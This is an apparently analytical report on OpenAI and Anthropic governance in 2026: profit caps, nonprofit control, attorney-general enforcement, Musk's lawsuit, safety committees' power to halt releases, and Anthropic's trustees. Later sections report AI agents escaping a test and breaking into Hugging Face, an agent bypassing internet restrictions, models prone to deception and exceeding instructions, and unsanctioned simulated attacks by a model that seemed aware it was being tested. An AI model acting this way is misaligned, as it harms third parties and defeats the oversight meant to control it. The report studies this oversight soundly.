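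The $275 billion from the 2023 agreement can serve as an illustrative C, although later funding rounds must have changed the real total. The crossover is then about $372 billion. (Counting the nonprofit's own $6.08 billion claim would lower it to about $363 billion.)

| Total paid out (V) | Nonprofit's remainder under a fixed cap | Nonprofit's 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
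| $372 billion | $97 billion | $97 billion |
| $1 trillion | $725 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

Uncertainty about OpenAI's future favours the cap over a fixed stake for the nonprofit. Suppose OpenAI has an even chance of paying out $1 trillion or nothing. The average payout is $500 billion, which is what the company was worth at the restructuring. The nonprofit's 26% stake is then worth $130 billion on average, but the remainder it would receive under the cap is worth about $363 billion. This is the best argument for the critics' view, since OpenAI has always said that its success could be enormous.

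But holding C fixed favors the old arrangement. If every claim had grown by 20% a year, from a total of $275 billion, and OpenAI had paid none of them, C would have reached about $4.2 trillion after 15 years, and the crossover would have been about $5.7 trillion. A company that rose tenfold from $500 billion over the same period would be worth $5 trillion. The remainder would then be about $760 billion, less than the $1.3 trillion from a 26% stake. Tenfold growth in 15 years is about 17% a year, so the investors' ceilings would have risen faster than the company's value.

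OpenAI could have prevented the charity's share from shrinking by paying its investors early, but a company that spends everything it earns on data centres can't do that. Its need for capital would have kept reducing the charity's share even if the cap on profits had stayed. The critics are right that the nonprofit gave up most of the potential profit it was promised in 2019. The exchange may have been reasonable compared with the 2023 terms, but those terms were already a concession to investors at the charity's expense.

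The comparison also depends on the Foundation's warrant, a right to more shares after tenfold growth. The warrant adds nothing if the company grows less than that. If it raised the Foundation's holding to a fraction s, the crossover would move from C/0.74 to C/(1 − s). With C fixed at $275 billion and the company worth $5 trillion, the Foundation would need about 95% of the shares to match the old remainder, which no warrant is likely to provide.

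Not for Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed. As OpenAI describes the warrant, the number of extra shares depends on the share price at the end of a 15-year period, which partly answers the concern. Reaching the target in year five rather than year fifteen would then earn the Foundation nothing more. A long pause could still leave the final price below the target, so the Foundation has some financial reason to oppose one.

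### Two other ways to share the gains

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a different limit in *The Windfall Clause* (2019). An AI company would promise to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits it could not earn without a fundamental, economically transformative breakthrough. The money would benefit humanity broadly, and especially people harmed by the AI that generated the profits. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the idea as a middle way for companies that adopt it voluntarily, since taxes may not be enough if a few laboratories collect most of the profit.

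OpenAI's cap depended on each investor's return relative to their investment, so it could in principle take effect at a modestly successful company. A windfall clause depends on the company's total profits and does not reduce investors' returns until those profits are extraordinary. It then takes only part of the excess, whereas the cap took all of it. If a clause claimed half of annual profits above $1 trillion, for example, a company that earned $1.2 trillion would donate $100 billion and its shareholders would keep the rest. Investors should find this easier to accept than a cap, especially early on, when such profits seem remote. However, the clause would not require a very profitable company to donate anything if its profits fell short of the threshold.

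Anthropic has no profit cap. According to Boston 25 News, it has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund. This pledge is closer to the OpenAI Foundation's stake than to a cap, because the fund would gain from any increase in Anthropic's value. The percentage is much smaller, though. If Anthropic eventually paid out $1 trillion, an undiluted 5% stake would yield $50 billion.

Reports differ on whether the founders' separate 80% pledge covers all their wealth or only their personal Anthropic equity, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes it. The pledge costs outside investors nothing, which is probably why it could coexist with a stock-market listing.

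### Who could enforce these promises

The nonprofit and the attorneys general were best placed to enforce the 2019 cap. The nonprofit could insist on it because it was a term of the agreements that partners signed, and the attorneys general could sue the nonprofit's directors if they gave away its assets for too little. In 2025 the nonprofit's board unanimously approved the exchange that ended the cap, and the attorneys general agreed not to object. The public, which the cap was meant to benefit, had no vote in the decision.

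The Foundation's shares are more secure because it already owns them. It can defend them in court like any other shareholder, and the attorneys general can act if its directors misuse them. The warrant is a contractual right that the Foundation can enforce, although outsiders do not know its exact terms. The $25 billion grant commitment is weaker because OpenAI announced it without a timetable, so it would be hard to show that the Foundation had broken it.

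How firmly a windfall clause would bind a company depends on the document that contains it. The company could sign a contract with a charity that had the right to sue, or it could publish a promise. The contract would be much harder to abandon, though the company and the charity could still agree to change it.

Anthropic's pledges look the hardest to enforce. The public benefit fund should be able to protect its shares once it owns them, but no outsider appears to have a right to demand the transfer before then. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could press for the transfer through the directors it elects, though it has no similar power over the founders' own shares. Investors can sue over false statements in a listing document, but they would have little reason to sue over a broken pledge to charity, because it would not cost them anything.

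### Whether a cap changes what a company does

A cap on profit can sometimes make investors more careful. Suppose OpenAI must choose between a safe plan that is certain to pay out $275 billion and a reckless one with an even chance of $2 trillion or nothing. Investors whose caps total $275 billion prefer the safe plan, since the reckless one would give them only about $138 billion on average. Uncapped investors who own 74% of the shares would do better on average with the reckless plan, which would give them $740 billion, compared with about $204 billion from the safe one.

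This effect depends on the company being valuable enough for investors to approach their caps. Around the time of Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's employees were selling shares at a valuation of $80 billion, while the capped claims totalled $275 billion. Most holders still had much to gain from growth, which would explain why the cap did not visibly make staff or Microsoft more willing to accept the board's decision.

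The cap also gives the nonprofit the opposite financial incentive. It would receive almost nothing from the safe plan and more than $860 billion on average from the reckless one, so only its duty to the mission would discourage it from choosing the reckless plan. The 20% annual increase in the cap compensated investors for waiting, which might have made a pause easier for them to accept. But it also moved investors further from their caps, and only investors near a cap have a reason to avoid large gambles.

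A company can also forgo revenue without a cap on profit. Anthropic says in its listing document that it chose not to develop image and video generation, which it considered commercially attractive, to direct computing power towards its research and safety priorities. The decision may also have made commercial sense for a company short of computing power.

The AGI clause bore more directly on OpenAI's conduct than the profit cap did. While the clause was in force, OpenAI could have built AGI and kept it off the market without owing Microsoft, its largest investor, access to it. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 with no exception for AGI, so OpenAI would probably find it harder to withhold the technology.

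## Whether nonprofit control survived OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's December 2024 restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. The restructuring it completed on 28 October 2025 ended the company's profit cap, but the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to choose the company's directors.

### How the plan changed

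Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review on 9 October 2024, when the plan was known only from news coverage. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In April 2025, about two weeks before the letter *Not for Private Gain* appeared, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) dismissed the petition as a set of "serious misconceptions", but by then the company had agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

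Jennings's office credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The office has an interest in taking the credit, but the claim is plausible because OpenAI had raised money that investors could reclaim if it did not restructure in time. An attorney general could therefore seriously harm the company just by delaying the restructuring.

### Why the attorneys general had a say

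Unlike a company, a charity has no shareholders who can sue if its directors give away its assets, and the people it is meant to help are often too numerous or too hard to identify to sue for themselves. State law therefore lets the attorney general act for them. In OpenAI's case, Delaware's attorney general represents "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if incorporated elsewhere, and OpenAI does both.

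Attorney General Jennings issued a statement of no objection to the restructuring, and Attorney General Bonta signed a memorandum agreeing not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions, but neither endorsed it. They negotiated these terms, so no court has decided whether charity law would have required more.

### What the Foundation can decide

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole." The Delaware terms make the same distinction. This wording supports the critics who describe the removal power as non-exclusive.

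Both powers come from a special class of shares called Class N, which has nothing to do with Anthropic's shares of the same name. The Foundation keeps the powers for as long as it holds these shares, and only its own board can decide to give them up. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- sell itself or a material part of its assets
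- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that can vote on the election of directors, with some exceptions
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N shares

These vetoes protect the Foundation from the company's managers and investors, but they are no protection if the Foundation's own directors want the change.

The company must also give the Foundation the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. This partly meets the critics' demand for a nonprofit with its own resources. However, Not for Private Gain found no public sign by September 2026 that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but had not yet appointed a chief executive.

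### The rule for safety decisions

On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and the same rule binds the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The directors may weigh profit on everything else, and OpenAI has not explained publicly what counts as a safety or security issue. Postponing a release for more testing clearly counts, but the speed at which the company builds data centres might not, although it affects how soon more dangerous models arrive. Directors who wanted to consider profit could call a decision commercial. They might not need to, because OpenAI believes that it has to raise a great deal of money to carry out its mission, so a director who sincerely considers only the mission could still worry about lost revenue.

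Not for Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this rule because in July 2026 its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber tests three days later. This is good evidence of poor judgement inside the company but weaker evidence of a breach, because the rule binds directors, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they considered these decisions.

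### Notice and enforcement

The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or any material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares. It must also give notice before it agrees to move either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days start only once the notice contains all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Delaware's attorney general is also entitled to advance notice of significant governance changes.

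Notice gives the attorneys general time to act, but not a veto. If California's attorney general thinks OpenAI has broken the terms, the dispute goes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no penalties, so the court would have to choose a remedy. Bonta's promise not to object also depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him, so he could presumably reconsider if OpenAI had hidden something important. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent.

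The public can check very little of this. Senior people from the company must meet the California office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year, but nothing about these meetings is public. Not for Private Gain reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments in September 2026. It rated five as met, presumed that OpenAI was meeting another eight because it saw no sign of a breach, and found no definite violation of any of the 20. OpenAI must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and the first was due soon after the review.

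### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original purpose himself. Musk, who had given the nonprofit $38 million, accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust, which means using charitable assets for another purpose. He also claimed they had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped. The Daily Journal reports that his lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos.

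On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims, deciding unanimously that he had sued too late. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Fortune, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also did not decide on Microsoft's role or on OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims.

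Molo said he planned to appeal, and Musk promised to take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports an appeal to that court in a separate trade secrets case brought by Musk's company xAI. An appeal against the May verdict would be difficult because Musk's deadline for suing depends on facts, which appeals courts are reluctant to reconsider. According to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the judge said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

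The verdict does not settle whether the 2025 restructuring was lawful, because it depended on whether the harm to Musk came before cut-off dates that ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim. In August 2021 OpenAI still had its profit cap and a nonprofit that managed the business directly, so a donor who sued then would have had much less to complain about than one who sued after the restructuring. When a charity changes gradually, its donors may run out of time to sue before they have a strong case.

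Musk was also poorly placed to defend the public's interest because he owned a rival AI company, and OpenAI's lawyer called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* treats the outcome as a sign that it is hard to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. If so, enforcement depends mostly on the attorneys general and the Foundation's own directors.

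### Two boards with nearly the same members

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board and the committee on 9 September 2026. Christiano previously led alignment research at OpenAI and was one of Anthropic's first trustees.

Christiano's appointment came seven weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. It clearly satisfied Delaware's version of the requirement. California's version requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. That could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, which would rule out a new recruit. But even the critical *OpenAI Report Card*, which graded the company's first year under the agreement,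 accepts that his appointment met the requirement.

The same critics say that OpenAI met the minimum "but not the intent". If the company's board unanimously approved a plan that Kolter and Christiano both opposed, the two would need four more votes on the Foundation's board to stop it, assuming all 11 Foundation directors vote and a simple majority decides. Those votes would have to come from people who had just approved the plan as directors of the company. Part of OpenAI's answer is to require directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties.

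There is a reasonable case for some overlap, since people who sit on the company's board should be better informed than the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. But Kolter can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and he receives the same information as its directors. Christiano is also a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. If observers can learn what they need to know, the other nine do not have to sit on both boards to stay informed.

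According to Not for Private Gain, six of the nine shared directors also have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman has invested in companies that work with OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which buy OpenAI's products.

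Some of these conflicts are more serious than others. A bank that uses ChatGPT has much less to gain from OpenAI's growth than a fund that builds data centres for AI. The California terms require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but let the board itself decide whether a relationship could compromise a director's judgement.

### Has the Foundation ever opposed the company?

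The nonprofit's clearest act of opposition was dismissing Altman in 2023, under a different board and the old structure. More recently, Kolter testified at Musk's trial that his committee had twice formally asked to delay a model. He said its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that the company had not resisted. Outsiders know little about when or why the committee did this.

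There is no public record of the Foundation removing a company director or refusing any approval the company needs from it. This might be because the directors agree with management, because people who sit on both boards settle their disagreements before the Foundation has to vote, or because those people never seriously consider the decisions as directors of a charity. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

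Supporters of the restructuring point to the Foundation's legal rights. When the deal closed, Taylor maintained that the nonprofit was still in control. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware welcomed a solution that kept the nonprofit in control while giving the company flexibility to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). OpenAI can add that the Foundation now has a very large shareholding as well as the right to appoint the board.

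Critics point to the people who exercise those rights. KPBS (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond when the news organisation CalMatters asked how it would preserve the Foundation's independence. Taylor's trial testimony gave them another argument. When he was asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety". He may only have meant that the company does the technical work, but that is an odd way to describe a nonprofit whose committee can overrule the company on safety.

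Not for Private Gain gave the most balanced of the critics' verdicts in November 2025, calling the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal. The legal powers do seem substantially better, since the Foundation can replace the company's whole board and would have lost all oversight of the business under the first plan. The Foundation's control is more than nominal, but most of the directors who would decide whether to use it against the company's commercial interests also run the company.

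Christiano's appointment to the board may help, since he is unusually willing to criticise the industry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI developers, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

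### What a stock-market listing would change

OpenAI's chief financial officer told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. A month earlier, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the appointments of Vélez and Vince to a possible listing that year.

Selling new ordinary shares to the public would not by itself weaken the Foundation's right to appoint directors, because that right belongs to the Class N shares, however many other shares exist. But it would reduce the Foundation's stake in the company's value. Not for Private Gain estimates that a funding round in March 2026 may already have cut that stake from 26% to about 22%.

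A smaller stake could also make it easier to remove directors against the Foundation's wishes, since a two-thirds vote of shareholders can dismiss some of them. If that vote counts all the ordinary shares, including the Foundation's, removing a director the Foundation supports would take about 90% of the remaining votes when the Foundation holds 26%, and about 86% when it holds 22%. Public investors would seldom be that united, and the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

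A bigger change could come if banks or investors ask OpenAI to rearrange its share classes before it lists. The memorandum does not mention a listing, so Not for Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's rights and the safety committee's contract will survive one. Any material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares would need the consent of the Foundation's board, after 21 days' notice to California. Nine of that board's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company seeking to list.

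## Who can stop a model release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has formal authority to stop a model release, while Anthropic's trustees do not. Both companies halted work on their models in 2026, and management seems to have made most of those decisions itself.

### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's board set up the committee on 28 May 2024, six months after Altman's reinstatement as chief executive. Its first members included Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and they had 90 days to make safety recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. At this stage the committee could only advise the board, and Altman helped to write its advice while serving as chief executive.

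Later that year Altman and Taylor left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The Decoder describes the new committee as an independent body that oversees safety in the development and release of models. In 2025 agreements with the attorneys general put its power to halt a release in writing. Kolter said the agreements confirmed that the committee could delay or block releases, according to UNB. He is the only person the California memorandum names apart from the state's attorney general (Fortune, 2025), so a good deal may depend on him.

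Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, also advises the US government's AI testing centre. The OpenAI Foundation says he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations there. All the other committee members except Kolter sit on the company's board. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are all still members, they outnumber Kolter and Christiano by three to two. Halting a release would then require at least one of those three to overrule a company they help direct.

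The committee can halt releases or require the company to reduce a risk in other ways. It also has a contractual right to approve company actions on safety and security. That right might extend to training runs, but outsiders cannot tell because, as Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

Senior managers brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee carries out a final review before release. This arrangement works best for a finished model. OpenAI's agents began using an improvised message board in May 2026, two months before some of them broke into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the early signs. After the break-in, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, so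 managers could not have told the committee during that time.

OpenAI also has written rules for its staff, called the Preparedness Framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The framework calls for OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the highest level, Critical. However, the text, dated April 2025, does not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

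In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking this one, but according to Not For Private Gain, it omits the first document's commitment to stop development at the Critical level and applies mostly to models that OpenAI has released to outsiders.

### Who approves a release at Anthropic

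Anthropic's main safety rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document that requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough for release. If a model needed the stronger safeguards, they had to share their decision with the board and the Trust before going ahead. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. The trustees had no vote on releases or policy changes.

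The trustees may since have gained better access to evidence. According to *The Filing*, a blog post on DEV Community, they can ask for outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, approve the reviewers and receive regular safety briefings. The post is a weak source because it appeared while Anthropic's listing documents were still confidential. If it is right, the trustees can judge whether a model is dangerous without relying entirely on management, though they still need directors to act on what they learn.

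Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. A Reuters report carried by KSL names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust appointed Narasimhan, who according to Anthropic has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. It probably chose Liddell too, as loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, works out by elimination. (loops is a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong.)

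The members of this committee look more independent of management than most of OpenAI's, since only the Trust can remove them without cause. But the Reuters report doesn't mention any power to halt a release, and a Delaware board committee has only the authority that the board or the company's governing documents give it. Without that power, Narasimhan and Liddell would have to persuade the full board to stop a release. They must also take shareholders' interests into account, while OpenAI's committee may consider only the mission.

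### Can the Trust block a decision?

Shortly before Anthropic made its prospectus public in October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trust could block important decisions under terms the company had not disclosed. The report appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), seems to describe a weaker body. The Trust votes on electing and removing directors, but not on other matters that go to shareholders generally. It also does not manage daily operations, according to Financial Express.

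The two accounts are compatible if "block" refers to powers narrower than a general veto. For example, under the certificate Anthropic adopted in September 2026, the company could convert the Trust's share into ordinary stock only if the Trust agreed. The Trust's directors on Anthropic's board can also vote down anything that needs board approval, if they have enough votes. Neither power lets the trustees themselves forbid a release.

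The Trust Agreement, or a separate voting agreement that the Trust seems to have signed, could still contain a wider veto. Neither was public when loops wrote in early October. They might equally restrict the Trust, and loops raises the possibility that the voting agreement limits whom it can appoint. Judging by the prospectus and the certificate, the Trust probably has the power to make appointments and some protection for its own rights, but no power to halt a release.

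According to loops, the Trust has a right to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. This is presumably to give trustees time to object through their directors. "Transfer" probably means giving the model itself to someone else, so it would not cover an ordinary launch, in which customers use a model that stays on computers Anthropic controls. For launches, the trustees seem to depend on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company can rewrite.

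Advance notice would have been of limited use for much of 2026 because the Trust's directors lacked a majority. Jay Kreps resigned from one of the Trust's four board seats in May, and it was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by other shareholders, and the certificate let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. If the Trust's three directors had voted to stop a model and the other three had disagreed, he would have decided. The trustees could have avoided this by filling the seat.

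### Who made the decisions in 2026

Anthropic made a future halt less likely in February, when it dropped an unconditional pledge to pause development if it could not make a model safe. The company had made that pledge in addition to a commitment, in its original 2023 policy, to hold back any model that was too risky until it had adequate safeguards. Under the new version of the policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

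If Anthropic followed its existing rules, the board approved this change, and the trustees could comment on it but not veto it. Shareholders did not have to vote because the pledge was in a company policy, not the certificate. Anthropic had loosened a promise in the same policy before. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level, including detailed warning signs, by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without those warning signs. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated".

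OpenAI's first big halt of the year came in August, after the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. At that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

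Fraza's *OpenAI призупинила тестування штучного інтелекту через нові ризики*, a Ukrainian news report, quotes Altman as requiring stronger evidence that models remain aligned with human goals throughout training. The fact that Altman explained the new approach himself suggests that management made the decision, though it does not rule out pressure from the committee, which OpenAI said would oversee the investigation into the attack.

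It is also unclear who approved the restart. On 1 September, four days after resuming its largest run, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. It had promised to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not done so and was improvising the safeguards. The public does not know whether the committee reviewed the decision that these safeguards were good enough.

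Anthropic had a similar problem over the summer, when its models gained access to other organisations' systems during badly configured tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Management probably made the decision, since the company announced it, but the role of the board and the trustees is unclear.

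OpenAI stopped training again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got round restrictions on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. In response, OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The company announced this as its own decision, and it is again unclear whether the committee was involved.

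At the end of the month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. The headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* gives the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

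This was the clearest case of a halted release in 2026, and a senior manager announced it. Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral", meaning that no government or other outside body appears to have required it. The committee may have asked for more data or warned that it would refuse approval, but OpenAI has not disclosed when or how the committee uses its authority.

### Would management have stopped anyway?

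A company can evidently halt work on a model without an outside body forcing it to. OpenAI's managers had reasons for caution, since researchers and officials were calling for stronger oversight after the Hugging Face attack, and few customers want a model that goes beyond its instructions.

The halts also did fairly little commercial damage. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it had just released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and expected to release more models soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. It also planned to build later versions on the same base model. Jackson is right that there was some damage, because the news came a day before OpenAI's developers' conference and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI did not have to give up its place among the leading developers.

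A lock matters most when management wants to release a model. The best evidence that a lock can work in that situation is Kolter's testimony about the two delays his committee requested, which indicates that at least one outside check on management has worked to some extent. But it is hard to tell whether management gave up anything important or was willing to wait anyway without knowing which models the committee delayed and for how long.

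The committee could also have influenced decisions without visibly taking part, because managers who expect it to reject a model have a reason to withdraw the model before the final review. This could have happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, but the public announcement would have looked much the same if managers had not considered the committee at all. It is therefore difficult to count the shelving of Astra as evidence for or against the lock.

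OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, two days after rating it Critical. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, and had done so more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, and the institute had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The committee could reasonably have accepted the safeguards on the public version, but without its reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it approved the release carefully or just failed to object.

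Most of the trouble in 2026 began before any release decision. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, and the agent that consulted a chatbot was still in training. A power that applies only at launch would have come too late in both cases. If the committee's right of approval covers training and internal testing, it could be much more useful than the better-known power over releases, provided managers report problems to the committee early enough.

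Jackson concludes that governments should assess new models and decide whether they are safe to release, since competitors have strong incentives to press ahead while one company waits. Anthropic has a similar worry about competitors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its prospectus as saying that it will allow outside evaluators into the company and will not slow development on its own. Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, NDTV Profit reports. But if the trustees came to believe that Anthropic should stop while its rivals continued, their directors would have to win a board vote against managers who had already told investors that the company would not stop alone.

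## What Anthropic's trustees have done since 2023

Anthropic's trustees influence the company mainly by electing directors, so most of their public record consists of appointments. They have been slow to appoint both directors and new trustees.

### Who has served as a trustee

Only one of the five people who became trustees in September 2023 is still there: the chair, Neil Buddy Shah.

| Date | Change | Trustees serving |
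|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic announces the first five | 5 |
| December 2023 | Jason Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Paul Christiano leaves | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 |
| 21 January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson leave | 3 |
| 9 July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 |
| 4 August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 |
| 21 October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

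Matheny left to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to lead AI safety at a US government institute, according to a note later added to Anthropic's original announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The remaining trustees did not choose a new trustee until June 2025, when they picked Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. When Bahl and Robinson left, Anthropic (2026) said only that they had "concluded their terms". Trustees serve one-year terms, so they can leave when a term ends without anyone having to explain why.

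Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, served on the Trust for little more than six months. In January he was planning to move to Stanford University that summer. In August he left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments. He reports to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*.

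Trustees own no Anthropic shares, but a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason not to upset management. Nothing suggests that this influenced Cuéllar, and his January plans make it unlikely that he expected the offer. But he moved straight from the Trust to the company, so the Trust apparently either has no waiting period for such moves or did not apply one.

Press reports differ on the Trust's size, mostly because they count different things. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* counted four trustees in July and reported that Anthropic planned to add a fifth. In August, Business Standard called the Trust a "four-person body", which seems to include Cuéllar, who was leaving. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a copy of a November news report, mentions "the five trustees", which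 is the number of seats.

*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Stubbs took one of two empty seats, joining Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. This is the latest known change, so four trustees appear to be serving, with one seat empty. Kahn dates the remaining vacancy to Cuéllar's departure, but the Trust was already one trustee short when he left. It has not had five trustees since December 2023, and it has had only three for more than half of its existence.

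### The directors they elected

The trustees first appointed Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data software company Confluent, to Anthropic's board. They then appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. The table lists their appointments alongside the dates that TIME reported in 2024 for the second and third seats.

| Director | Trustees could fill the seat from | Joined | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
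| Jay Kreps | 2023 | May 2024 | Several months |
| Reed Hastings | July 2024 | May 2025 | 10 months |
| Chris Liddell | November 2024 | February 2026 | 15 months |
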